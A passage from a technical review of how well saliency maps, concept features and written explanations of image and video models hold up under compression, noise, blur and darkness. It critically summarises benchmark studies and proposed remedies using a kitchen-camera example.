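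An average over clips can hide failures too. A similarity of 0.80 could mean that 190 clips scored 0.84 and ten scored 0.04. The tester should report the median and the average of the worst 5% of clips, and look at those clips. Some will have scored low by chance, so it's worth rerunning them with new seeds. If the same clips fail again, they may have something in common, such as a dark jug on a dark counter.

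One extreme value can also dominate an average. When Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on 100 photographs with the network EfficientViT-B1, a single photograph raised the average maximum sensitivity to 276, while the median was 0.71. On another network, MaxViT-S, the method failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 photographs, yet its median was only 0.77. A report therefore has to give the number of failed maps beside the median.

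### What a report must state

Dembinsky and colleagues note that the field has no standard evaluation protocol or agreed set of metrics, so readers can't assume any setting that a report leaves out. Even small omissions can matter a lot. Nishankar and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's maximum sensitivity on the transformer ViT-B/16 with two pieces of software and got 1.94 and 0.27. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer, although they describe the same layer in both cases. The two measurements also used different numbers of photographs, 1,000 and 100.

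A report should publish the score for every clip, so that readers can resample the results themselves, and should state:

- **Model:** the exact weights, the input resolution, and which frames of each clip reach the model.
- **Class explained:** the class predicted for the clean clip or for the corrupted one, and whether the maps explain its raw score or its probability.
- **Reference input:** the colour or blur width for each method and each masking score, and whether it stays fixed across severities.
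- **Layer:** its name in the code and the size of its grid, along with the software and version.
- **Normalisation:** whether the maps keep their signs, how the software rescales them, and the resolution at which the tester compares them.
- **Corruption parameters:** the formula or encoder, the value at each severity, the order of combined corruptions, and the resolution at which the tester applied them.
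- **Retention:** the figure for each corruption and severity, and how the scores treat clips whose predicted class changed.
- **Alignment:** how the tester found the shift in each frame, and which part of the picture the comparison covers.
- **Controls:** the noise floor, and the results for random weights, an edge detector and unrelated clips.
- **Seeds:** the seeds for the noise, the masks and the regions, with the number of masked copies or steps and the number of repeated runs.

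## What tests on degraded images and video have found

There is little direct evidence on how well explanations hold up on degraded video. No published benchmark appears to score several explanation methods on real footage corrupted at several severities. The large video benchmarks score predictions instead. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* tests predictions under realistic corruptions, and *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy and Gushchin, 2026) covers 30 video classifiers and 14 adversarial attacks. Most of the evidence on explanations comes from still images. For example, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods under noise.

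### Compression, noise and low contrast in medical images

Repetto and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They ran eight of the methods on four convolutional networks and the other two on four transformers. Those eight include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, two Grad-CAM variants (Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM), and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.

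The researchers lowered the contrast of every test image, compressed it as a JPEG, or added speckle noise. They don't state how strong the corruptions were or give results by severity, so the study can't show when explanations start to fail. They compared the clean and corrupted maps with three scores: convolution density agreement (which compares smoothed maps), SSIM and Euclidean distance. These are the results for JPEG compression of the skin photographs, averaged over the four convolutional networks:

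| Method | Agreement (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Euclidean distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 42.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.71 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.28 | 17.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.60 | 48.8 |
| FinerCAM | 0.65 | 0.57 | 51.7 |
| Input × gradient | 0.61 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.28 | 15.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 | 0.35 | 13.5 |

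Repetto and colleagues conclude that no method scores best on every measure under natural noise. Grad-CAM++ ranks first on agreement but sixth on distance. They call SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, but in their appendix Grad-CAM++ ranks first under natural noise.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the scores. Euclidean distance depends on how large a map's values are, and a gradient map is mostly close to zero while a Grad-CAM map has broad bright areas. Suppose the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.03 in a SmoothGrad map and 0.4 in a Grad-CAM++ map, both 224 by 224 pixels. If the corrupted SmoothGrad map highlights completely different pixels from the clean one, the distance is $224 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{2} = 9.5$. If the Grad-CAM++ map keeps its shape and fades by a third, the distance is 30. SmoothGrad would look three times as steady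 even though its explanation had changed completely. Agreement has the opposite bias, towards broad, smooth maps.

Comparing similar kinds of map avoids most of this problem. Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on all three scores in the table, and also in the averages for speckle noise and low contrast on the skin photographs. Both methods produce maps on the same coarse grid, so the difference can't come from the grid.

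The pattern was similar for transformers. The researchers compared AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, with LibraGrad, which changes how gradients pass back through the network. They combined LibraGrad with Grad-CAM++. After JPEG compression of the skin photographs, LibraGrad scored higher on agreement (0.73 to 0.60), but AttnLRP scored higher on SSIM (0.66 to 0.47) and had a smaller distance (10.3 to 63.8).

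### Changed predictions in the medical results

Repetto and colleagues don't mention excluding images whose predicted class changed, and there must have been many. JPEG compression lowered accuracy on the skin photographs by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the network. Speckle noise cut ResNet-50's accuracy on X-rays from 94% to 64%, so the predicted class changed for at least 30% of them. Some of the maps that changed may therefore correctly reflect a new prediction.

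Lower contrast gives the clearest evidence, because it reduced the convolutional networks' accuracy on the skin photographs by at most one point. With ResNet-50, SSIM was 0.95 for Grad-CAM++ but only 0.36 for the plain gradient. The researchers' statement that explanations changed considerably in this condition is true of the gradient maps, but hardly of Grad-CAM++. The gradient maps may still be correct, since local gradients can change with contrast while the class stays the same.

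The study also included a search for adversarial changes to 100 images for each method. No pixel value could change by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the predicted class had to stay the same. On the skin photographs with ResNet-50, the SSIM of Grad-CAM++ was 0.53 under attack, compared with 0.78 under JPEG compression. SmoothGrad scored 0.62 under attack and 0.61 under compression. Grad-CAM++ was therefore steadier than SmoothGrad under compression but less steady under attack, so adversarial scores are a poor basis for choosing a method for kitchen cameras.

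### Class activation maps under noise

Sarkar and colleagues compared six methods from the Grad-CAM family on 1,000 images from each of five datasets. They used four networks and altered the images in eight ways, including Gaussian noise, blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks. They scored each method by multiplying its maps' consistency when the class stayed the same by their responsiveness when the class changed.

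Grad-CAM++ scored highest in every main comparison, at 0.41 to 0.48. Grad-CAM scored 0.36 to 0.43 and HiResCAM 0.33 to 0.38, while XGradCAM, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM all scored below 0.27. In a separate test at three severities, Eigen-CAM scored highest at the mildest level, with 0.64 to 0.76 for everything except adversarial attacks. Sarkar and colleagues explain that Eigen-CAM's maps don't depend on the class, so they stay the same under mild noise, but also when stronger noise changes the prediction.

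There are several reasons to doubt these figures:

- The 0.5 that a constant map would get is higher than any of the main scores for Grad-CAM++.
- Sarkar and colleagues describe Eigen-CAM's maps as almost unchanging, yet its main scores are only 0.21 to 0.24. If its consistency is close to 1, its responsiveness must be far below the 0.5 expected by chance.
- The mildest motion blur covers one pixel, and the mildest Gaussian blur has a width of 0.1 pixels. Neither changes the picture. No class could change, so responsiveness would be undefined, but the paper gives Grad-CAM scores of 0.384 and 0.388.
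- The medium and high severities have identical scores for every method and every kind of change. Poisson noise has results at three severities even though the paper says it has no strength setting.
- Sarkar and colleagues repeated one test with SLIC regions in place of QuickShift regions. All 48 scores fell by exactly 0.001, and all 48 error figures stayed the same. Separate measurements would almost never do this.

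The severity results are unusable until someone reproduces them, and the main ranking also needs checking. Repetto and colleagues independently found that Grad-CAM++ is steadier than Grad-CAM, which supports one part of that ranking.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks that diagnose malaria from images, provides better evidence on severity. For every network and explanation method, explanations became less stable as the corruption grew more severe, and no method stayed robust under heavy corruption. Even moderate Gaussian noise lowered the rank correlation between the maps for clean and corrupted images on every network except ResNet-18.

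Blur did less damage than noise in the malaria test. The paper attributes this to noise disrupting fine detail, while blur preserves the coarse shapes that matter for finding parasites. If so, the result may not apply to fine features such as a thin stream of water. The paper recommends having a person review an image when it is badly corrupted or the model has low confidence, instead of using the saliency map as a second check.

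### Whether a ranking carries over to another network

The medical results also show how much a ranking can depend on the network. The table compares Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad by SSIM, averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and natural corruption:

| Network | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | Combinations in which Grad-CAM++ led |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 9 of 9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 9 of 9 |
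| VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 4 of 9 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0 of 9 |

With the same images, corruptions and score, Grad-CAM++ did best on ResNet-50, while SmoothGrad did best on ConvNeXt. Repetto and colleagues' remark that Grad-CAM++ appears to be the most robust by SSIM therefore holds for only some of their networks.

Changing the network can also change what a method computes. On ConvNeXt, DeepLIFT and input × gradient have identical results for all three scores in all nine combinations. This is probably because the software has no DeepLIFT rule for GELU, ConvNeXt's activation function, and uses ordinary gradients instead. If so, the DeepLIFT results for ConvNeXt do not test DeepLIFT.

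Other studies give mixed evidence. Tětková and Hansen found similar tendencies on three convolutional networks. But in the FASS noise test and Elangovan and Ting's X-ray comparison, the ranking of networks depended on the explanation method. The X-ray reversal followed further training and involved no corruption, so it doesn't show that blur or noise causes such reversals.

Testing a few more networks may not settle the question, since even with eight, Nishankar and colleagues could distinguish only methods with very different average ranks. For the kitchen camera, it's more useful to test the two or three leading methods on the network the camera will use.

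### A deepfake detector on compressed video

The closest test to real footage is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Measuring Human–Model Alignment of Post-hoc Deepfake Evidence under Controlled Compression* (Semenova, 2026). Semenova tested whether a deepfake detector still relies, after compression, on the places that look suspicious to people. She used 1,754 frames from 343 fake videos in which people had already clicked on visible flaws, and compared each original frame with versions compressed by H.264 at CRF 28 and CRF 35.

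The detector, GenD, scores one frame at a time. To make a map, Semenova divided each frame into a 7 by 7 grid, blurred one cell at a time, and recorded how much the probability of "fake" changed. She then ranked the 49 cells and found the percentile of the cell the person had clicked. A random click would get a percentile of 0.5 on average.

For a stricter control, she gave each frame the click from another frame of the same dataset, chosen at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. This keeps the general pattern of clicks, which mostly fall on faces, but breaks the link between a click and its own frame. These are the results for the two larger datasets:

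| Dataset | Version | Average probability of "fake" | Predictions changed | Click percentile | Shuffled click percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Original | 0.386 | – | 0.887 | 0.801 |
| FaceForensics++ | CRF 28 | 0.349 | 9.8% | 0.895 | 0.802 |
| FaceForensics++ | CRF 35 | 0.336 | 14.4% | 0.888 | 0.806 |
| DeeperForensics | Original | 0.518 | – | 0.869 | 0.763 |
| DeeperForensics | CRF 28 | 0.449 | 14.3% | 0.874 | 0.764 |
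| DeeperForensics | CRF 35 | 0.410 | 21.8% | 0.863 | 0.763 |

Compression made the detector less confident, but the cells that people had clicked stayed near the top of the ranking. The real clicks scored higher than the shuffled ones in all six rows, by 0.42 to 0.47 of the possible improvement, with no clear decline under compression. A third dataset showed the same tendency, but it had only 28 frames and its differences weren't significant.

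However, shuffling doesn't fully control for the position of the face. A face may be on the left in one video and on the right in another, so a shuffled click can miss the face. The real click would then score better even if the detector were sensitive to the whole face rather than to the particular flaw. A better control would move the click to another part of the same face, such as from the mouth to an eye.

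Even on the original frames, GenD labelled only 36% of the fake FaceForensics++ frames and 50% of the fake DeeperForensics frames as fake. For most frames, the map therefore shows where blurring changes the probability of "fake" when the detector had labelled the frame real. The map also doesn't show the direction of the change, so a cell can rank highly because blurring it raised that probability.

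Semenova compared each map with a click, but not the clean and compressed maps with each other. Two maps can both rank the clicked cell highly and still differ a lot elsewhere. The thesis is reasonable evidence that moderate compression left GenD's most sensitive areas near the flaws that people noticed. It tested only one detector and one explanation method, so it can't show which method compression affects least. Because the detector works frame by frame, the thesis also can't show what happens to explanations of movement.

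### Skeletons with displaced joints

An earlier paper, *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), tested explanations of a network that recognises actions from the 3D positions of a person's joints, estimated by a depth camera, rather than from images. The researchers moved each joint by between 2.5 and 80 centimetres. The smallest displacement is within the camera's normal error of 1 to 7 centimetres, while the largest produces a shape that no longer resembles a human body.

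They compared random importance numbers with Grad-CAM and the older class activation mapping, or CAM, using clips of people jumping and writing. CAM multiplies each feature map by the weight that connects it to the class. The two methods ranked the joints identically, which follows from the mathematics if the network averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and then applies a linear classifier:

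$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A_p^k, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average of these slopes, so here its weights are CAM's weights divided by $Z$. Agreement between the CAM and Grad-CAM maps is therefore not evidence that either is right.

To test faithfulness, the researchers moved the joints that each method ranked highest and measured how much the predicted probability changed. For the writing action, which the network often got wrong, random rankings did better than CAM and Grad-CAM at every distance except 80 centimetres. The probability barely changed whichever joints they moved, so the test had little to measure. These small changes also pushed Relative Output Stability into the tens of millions, because that score divides by the change in the output.

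CAM and Grad-CAM were more stable than the random numbers at every distance, but random numbers are easy to beat. If the software draws new ones for each input, the random explanation will change even when nothing else does. The displacements were the same in every frame, so they cancel out when the software subtracts one frame from the next to calculate velocity. The test therefore shows little about errors that vary from frame to frame, which are more like flicker in real video.

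### Written answers that ignore the video

The available evidence on written explanations is indirect, because it comes from tests of models' answers. If a model gives the same answer whatever the video shows, its explanation of that answer probably doesn't describe what the model used to reach it.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, tested 11 models that answer questions about video. In one experiment, they replaced the real video with random noise and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next word. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

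$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{real}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{noise}}) = \sum_w P_{\text{real}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{real}}(w)}{P_{\text{noise}}(w)}$$

With noise, the divergence was 1.98 for a neutral question and 0.10 for a leading one, such as a question that lists the steps for making an omelette and then asks for the last action in the video. With a black screen, the divergence was 4.27 for a neutral question and 0.48 for a leading one.

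The researchers call the outputs under leading prompts nearly identical, which is slightly too strong. If they used natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.10 still allows a given word's probability to differ by up to about 22 percentage points. They also say in the abstract that several models behave this way, but in the main text they give these figures only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Even so, the experiment suggests a control for written explanations. Suppose a tester asks the kitchen model, "The person pours water into the glass. How can you tell?" The model may write that the jug tilts and the glass fills, both for the clean clip and for a heavily compressed one. Before calling that explanation stable, the tester should ask the same question about a clip of random noise. If the explanation stays the same, it came from the question, not the video. A neutral question, such as "What is the person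 doing, and how can you tell?", makes that less likely.

Models also handle missing and reordered frames poorly. Sethuraman and colleagues removed parts of videos and asked models to summarise what remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, correctly summarised 38% of the videos, compared with 78% for people. In a test of artificial anomalies, it detected 91.3% of changes to the picture, such as inserted objects or noise, but only 30.6% of changes in time, such as shuffled frames or cuts. If a poor connection drops the frames in which the glass fills, a model like this may still write that the glass fills, because that is what usually happens.

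The problem can start inside the model rather than in the picture. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a Qwen model's internal signals whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. It was right 73.1% of the time using signals from the part that processes images, but only 53.0% of the time using a late layer of the part that writes the answer. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the information about direction was present early on but had mostly become unreadable by the time the model answered, so a better recording might not help in such a case.

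They also split each frame into four copies, each showing a different quarter of the picture with black strips covering the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% on the full videos to 8%, while people could still answer most of the questions. Anyone who repeats this test should check that all four copies reach the model, because many video models use only some of the frames and may not receive the whole picture.

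### Compression compared with misleading subtitles

In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary corruptions. They asked 14 video-language models 9,800 questions, first about clean videos and then about the same videos with Gaussian noise, motion blur or heavy compression. In another condition, they added misleading captions, faulty subtitles or adversarial noise. Their main score, the resist rate, is the share of correct answers on clean videos that stay correct after the change. It differs from retention, which also counts wrong answers that stay the same.

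Noise, blur and compression tended to harm the models' answers less than misleading evidence did. Yang and colleagues scored only the answers, but this suggests that a false subtitle could also do more harm than compression to a written explanation. Higher accuracy on clean videos didn't reliably mean a higher resist rate. A model can also have a high resist rate because it didn't need the video to answer. The researchers reduced this problem by trying to remove questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

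For questions about the order of events, researchers shuffled or reversed the video frames and measured how often a model's correct answers changed. When the questions also required knowledge of the world, such as whether the steps of a procedure were in the right order, many open models almost never changed their answers, so they apparently weren't using the order of the frames. A high rate of changed answers is harder to interpret, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question after shuffling would change its answer half the time.

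Results on artificial corruptions may not hold in actual bad weather. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested video-language models on questions about driving. MiniCPM-V 4.5-8B did better than Cosmos-Reason2-8B under all four artificial corruptions but worse in every matching real condition. Real rain also creates reflections in the scene and leaves drops on the lens, and differences between the clips and questions could explain part of the reversal. The benchmark scores answers, not explanations, but a ranking of explanation methods could reverse in the same way. A tester who chooses a method using artificial rain or darkness should therefore repeat the comparison on some real footage from the camera.

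## Making explanations steadier

When the explanation map for a kitchen clip changes under corruption, the right remedy depends on the cause. The model may rely on different evidence in the degraded clip, the explanation method may react strongly to tiny input changes, or random sampling may make every run different. Smoothing can help if the method is the problem, but it can also hide a change in what the model relies on.

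A tester can first check whether sampling caused the change in the map. If the change is no larger than the noise floor, the method needs more samples. For a method with no random component, the tester can add noise to the video that is too faint to change the class scores. If the map still changes a lot, the method is probably sensitive to abrupt changes in the model's gradients.

The tester can check which regions the model relies on by hiding the same ones in both clips. Suppose hiding the stream lowers the raw score for "pouring water" by 4 in the clean clip and 0.3 in the dark one, while hiding the jug lowers it by 0.5 in the clean clip and 2.5 in the dark one. The model relies mainly on the stream in the clean clip and on the jug in the dark one, so the map should change too.

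The model and the explanation method can jointly cause unstable maps. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) links this instability to curvature in the model. Where the score bends sharply, its slope changes over a very short distance. A tester can deal with this by averaging the slopes or retraining the model.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

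$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) recommended adding noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of an image. They judged the maps by eye, and acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may faithfully describe what the network does.

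In the two-pixel example, the slope is 1 when the total brightness is below 1 and 0 when it is above. A total of 0.99 gives the map (1, 1), while a total of 1.01 gives (0, 0). With noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ on each pixel, SmoothGrad's averaging gives each pixel about 0.52 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so the jump almost disappears. But averaging keeps most of the effect of a large change in brightness. Each pixel's value still rises from 0 to about 0.83 between the clean frame (1, 1) and the dark frame (0.4, 0.4).

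Dark footage causes a problem for SmoothGrad. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, which adds noise to the map. At $\sigma = 0.15$, a mid-grey pixel almost never leaves the range, but a pixel with brightness 0.05 falls below black in 37% of copies.

A faster alternative replaces the sharp corners in the network's activation functions with smooth curves when computing the map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* found that this resisted deliberate manipulation about as well as SmoothGrad and took one pass through the network instead of the usual 10 to 50.

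Yeh and colleagues found that averaging noisy maps improved fidelity, but Subhash and colleagues cite evidence that it can make a map drastically less faithful. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) uses roughly the median of the noisy maps instead. This slightly lowered some methods' scores on ordinary faithfulness tests but raised them on the paper's own "robust" versions. The paper suggests that the original maps had overfitted to fragile details. But if the model uses those details in the actual frame, a faithful map of that frame should show them.

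### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November 2026, changes how Integrated Gradients divides the score. At each step $k$ from the reference input to the actual input, the method, ERIG, divides the change in the score among the pixels according to their squared slopes $g_i^2$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^{(k)}\big(f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\big), \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

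The shares at each step add up to the whole change, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly ERIG divides it. If two pixels have slopes of 2 and 0, they get 79% and 21% at $\tau = 3$, and 51% and 49% at $\tau = 100$. Changing weights cause part of the map's instability, and the paper proves that this part has an upper limit proportional to $1/\tau$. A very high temperature would give every pixel the same share, making the map perfectly steady but useless. The researchers chose $\tau = 3$ because faithfulness and localisation were near their best at that value.

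These are the results for ResNet101. IDGI is an earlier method that weights pixels directly by their squared slopes.

| Method | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Relative Input Stability (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.183 | 0.514 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.492 | 0.321 |
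| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.1 | 0.489 | 0.327 |

ERIG is 116 times as stable as IDGI when measured by maximum sensitivity. Much of that lead probably comes from scale, because ERIG spreads the total thinly over all the input values, and small values can only change by small amounts. Relative Input Stability corrects for scale, and by that measure ERIG is about 12 times as stable as its best rival on ResNet101 and 1.4 times as stable on the transformer ViT-Base.

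The same correction removes SmoothGrad's lead over Integrated Gradients on this network. SmoothGrad also had the lowest insertion score of the six methods on all six ImageNet networks in the main results. The comparison doesn't include the plain gradient, so the low scores may come from using gradients rather than from averaging them.

ERIG's faithfulness scores are about the same as those of the strongest competing methods, but the tests use only the pixels' ranking by credit. In the example above, a pixel with a slope of 0 still got 21% of the credit, and a ranking test wouldn't penalise that. The stability test used 50 small random changes to each of 100 photographs and didn't cover blur, darkness or compression.

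### Maps with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a mathematical guarantee for individual pixels. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise of $\sigma = 0.15$.
2. Compute a map for each copy and label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
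3. Give a pixel its more common label if a statistical test shows that the label would win in more than a share $\tau = 0.75$ of all such noisy copies.
4. Leave every other pixel without a label.

The guarantee is that a pixel's label stays the same for any change to the image with a total size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It covers the averaged labels, not the original map's numbers, and it doesn't show that the model used the pixels labeled "important".

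In principle, the guarantee covers blur and compression too, but in practice these change the image too much. If the values of a 224 by 224 colour image run from 0 to 1, changing every value by one step on the 0 to 255 scale produces a total change of 1.5, already 15 times the limit. Noise of $\sigma = 0.02$, the mildest level in the earlier worked example, produces a total change of about 7.8, as does compression with the same PSNR of 34 dB. The largest radius in the study was 0.22. A radius of 7.8 with the same threshold would require noise 11.5 times as strong as the whole range from black to white, which would completely destroy the picture.

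Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five networks, using 100 photographs. RISE and LRP gave the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. Integrated Gradients, applied at the input layer, gave almost no pixels a guaranteed label. When the researchers applied the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation to the last layer, nearly every pixel got a label, but the maps were almost constant grid patterns that located objects no better than chance. Control maps show that other stability scores can also be high for uninformative maps.

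To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the pixels labelled "important" and measured how much ResNet-18's confidence fell. At the input layer, RISE and LRP caused the steepest falls. At the last layer, the uninformative grid patterns also caused steep falls, which the researchers attribute to artefacts of deletion. The procedure is also slow. RISE with 6,000 masks and 100 noisy copies requires 600,000 model runs per image, which takes more than three hours at 50 runs a second.

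### Training the model to keep its map

If the model itself relies on different evidence in poor footage, retraining can change what it relies on. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, first trained an ordinary network on clean images and saved its Grad-CAM maps. They then trained a second network on degraded versions of the same images to minimise

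$$L = L_y + \omega_M L_M + \omega_b L_b$$

$L_y$ is the error in the predicted label, $L_M$ is the squared difference between the second network's map and the saved clean map, and $L_b$ is the error in estimating how degraded the image is. The weights $\omega$ set how much each term counts. Including $L_b$ lets one network handle several levels of degradation.

The researchers ran five experiments, covering blurred photographs, blurred images from wearable cameras, captions for blurred images, wrong colour balance, and outdoor scenes between day and night. They measured the correlation between each map and the ordinary network's clean map. Fine-tuning on blurred wearable-camera images without the map term raised this correlation by less than 44%, while the full method raised it by up to 229%. With wrong colour balance, fine-tuning alone made the maps less similar to the clean ones. The full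 method also improved the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues call this correlation "CAM Faithfulness", but it is closer to a measure of stability.

They also tested the maps on people, using ten images. In the first study, 32 participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each map represented the image's label. For blurred images, the clean maps averaged 7.8, the retrained network's maps 6.0 to 7.2, and the ordinary network's maps 3.1 to 5.0, depending on the blur.

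In the second study, 155 participants had to identify the blurred images. With weak blur, they chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with the ordinary maps and 9.5% with the retrained network's maps. With strong blur, the new maps didn't help them choose correctly, but participants still rated them as more helpful than the ordinary ones. The halved error rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the overall effect of map type on correct labels had a p-value of 0.043, above the researchers' threshold of 0.001, and because they had picked images whose ordinary maps clearly highlighted the wrong things under strong blur.

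### Does the retrained model still show what it used?

Suppose compression removes the stream of water, but the network has learned during training to highlight the place where the stream was. The explanation map could look right to a viewer even though the model relies on the jug to make its prediction.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the ordinary network's distorted maps "truly reflect the model reasoning". Retraining also made the predictions more accurate, so they argue that it changed the reasoning as well as the map, and conclude that the retrained network "sees through the bias". They also warn that someone could misuse such training to make an unfair model appear fair.

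The gain in accuracy supports their answer but doesn't prove it, because a network could get better at recognising blurred objects without relying on the places its map highlights. The new map is still a Grad-CAM map of the new network, but each of its cells can depend on much of the picture, so the cell over the stream could include evidence from the jug.

The study doesn't include a masking test that would settle this. A tester could cover the stream's location in the compressed clip with a fixed colour, then cover only the jug. If the score drops only when the jug is covered, the map is misleading. An engineer who wants to know why the original camera model fails at night should explain that model, because the retrained one may fail for different reasons or not at all.

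### Repairing attention under common corruptions

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) uses a similar idea, mainly to improve accuracy. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy so that its class activation maps, for both clean and corrupted images, match the frozen network's maps for the clean images. This training changes only the convolutional layers and alternates with ordinary training on the labels. AR2 uses corrupted images only at severity 3.

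The main score, mean corruption error (lower is better), compares a network's errors with those of a fixed baseline network, averaged over 15 types of corruption at five severities each.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 82.0 | 69.2 | not reported |
| AugMix, a data augmentation method | 42.5 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
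| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

AR2 has an advantage in this comparison because it trains a separate network for each corruption and tests it on that corruption, while AugMix uses one network for all 15. Fine-tuning also did surprisingly poorly. Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images lowered the error under Gaussian noise only from 186 to 166, compared with 37 for AR2. A better fine-tuning procedure might narrow the gap.

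A kitchen camera at night produces blur, noise and compression together, and it isn't clear which of the 15 networks should handle that footage. The study also has no scores for the maps. It shows eight examples in which the repaired network's map stays on the object, but doesn't measure how often this happens or whether the network relies on the highlighted region.

### Averaging over neighbouring frames

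In video, a tester can also smooth maps over time, but it helps to find out first how they flicker. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) scores Grad-CAM maps of heart ultrasound videos in four ways: the correlation between neighbouring maps, the movement of their centre, the overlap of their brightest 20%, and the share of the map inside the left ventricle. If neighbouring maps correlate poorly but the share inside the ventricle stays constant, the map is flickering within the ventricle rather than jumping elsewhere. For the kitchen camera, a tester could use the outline of the jug in place of the ventricle.

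Averaging each frame's explanation map with the maps before and after it reduces flicker but can hide a brief event. In an invented clip, for example, a jug's importance alternates between 0.70 and 0.30, and a stream of water appears only in frame 5. Averaging would steady the jug's importance but could hide the stream.

| Frame | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jug, original | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
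| Jug, averaged | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Stream, original | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Stream, averaged | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Averaging shrinks the jumps in the jug's importance from 0.40 to 0.13. But the stream, which was the most important region in frame 5, now ranks below the jug in every frame. The stream also seems to matter in frames 4 and 6, when no water was visible. Taking the median of three frames would be worse, because it would erase the stream completely and leave the jug's importance flickering.

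A tester shouldn't use a score such as Solopova and colleagues' region persistence index to choose how many frames to average, because averaging more frames will usually improve the score. It's safer to keep the original maps and check any brief peak by freezing that frame and measuring how far the class score falls. Averaging also blurs the maps of a moving object, such as a jug, unless the tester first shifts them to follow its motion.

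Some methods can produce coherent maps without averaging. *READ* derives the maps for all frames from a single breakdown of the model's computation. On three video datasets, its maps were more coherent than those from the methods it was compared with, but they still changed with the action.

### Steadier concepts in video

Flicker also affects concept explanations. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a hand pushing an object. Their autoencoders had 6,144 features, with 64 active for each patch of each frame. A slight change between frames can alter which 64 are active, so the feature for the hand may disappear for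 a frame and then return.

The researchers compared simple smoothing with training the autoencoder to produce steadier features. Their temporal objective rewards similar features at the same position in neighbouring frames and different features elsewhere. These results are for DINOv2, an image model, on 10,000 SSv2 clips. Autocorrelation measures how well a feature's value in one frame predicts its value in the next. Action accuracy is how often a simple classifier identifies the action correctly from the features, and reconstruction is the share of variation in the model's activity that the features capture.

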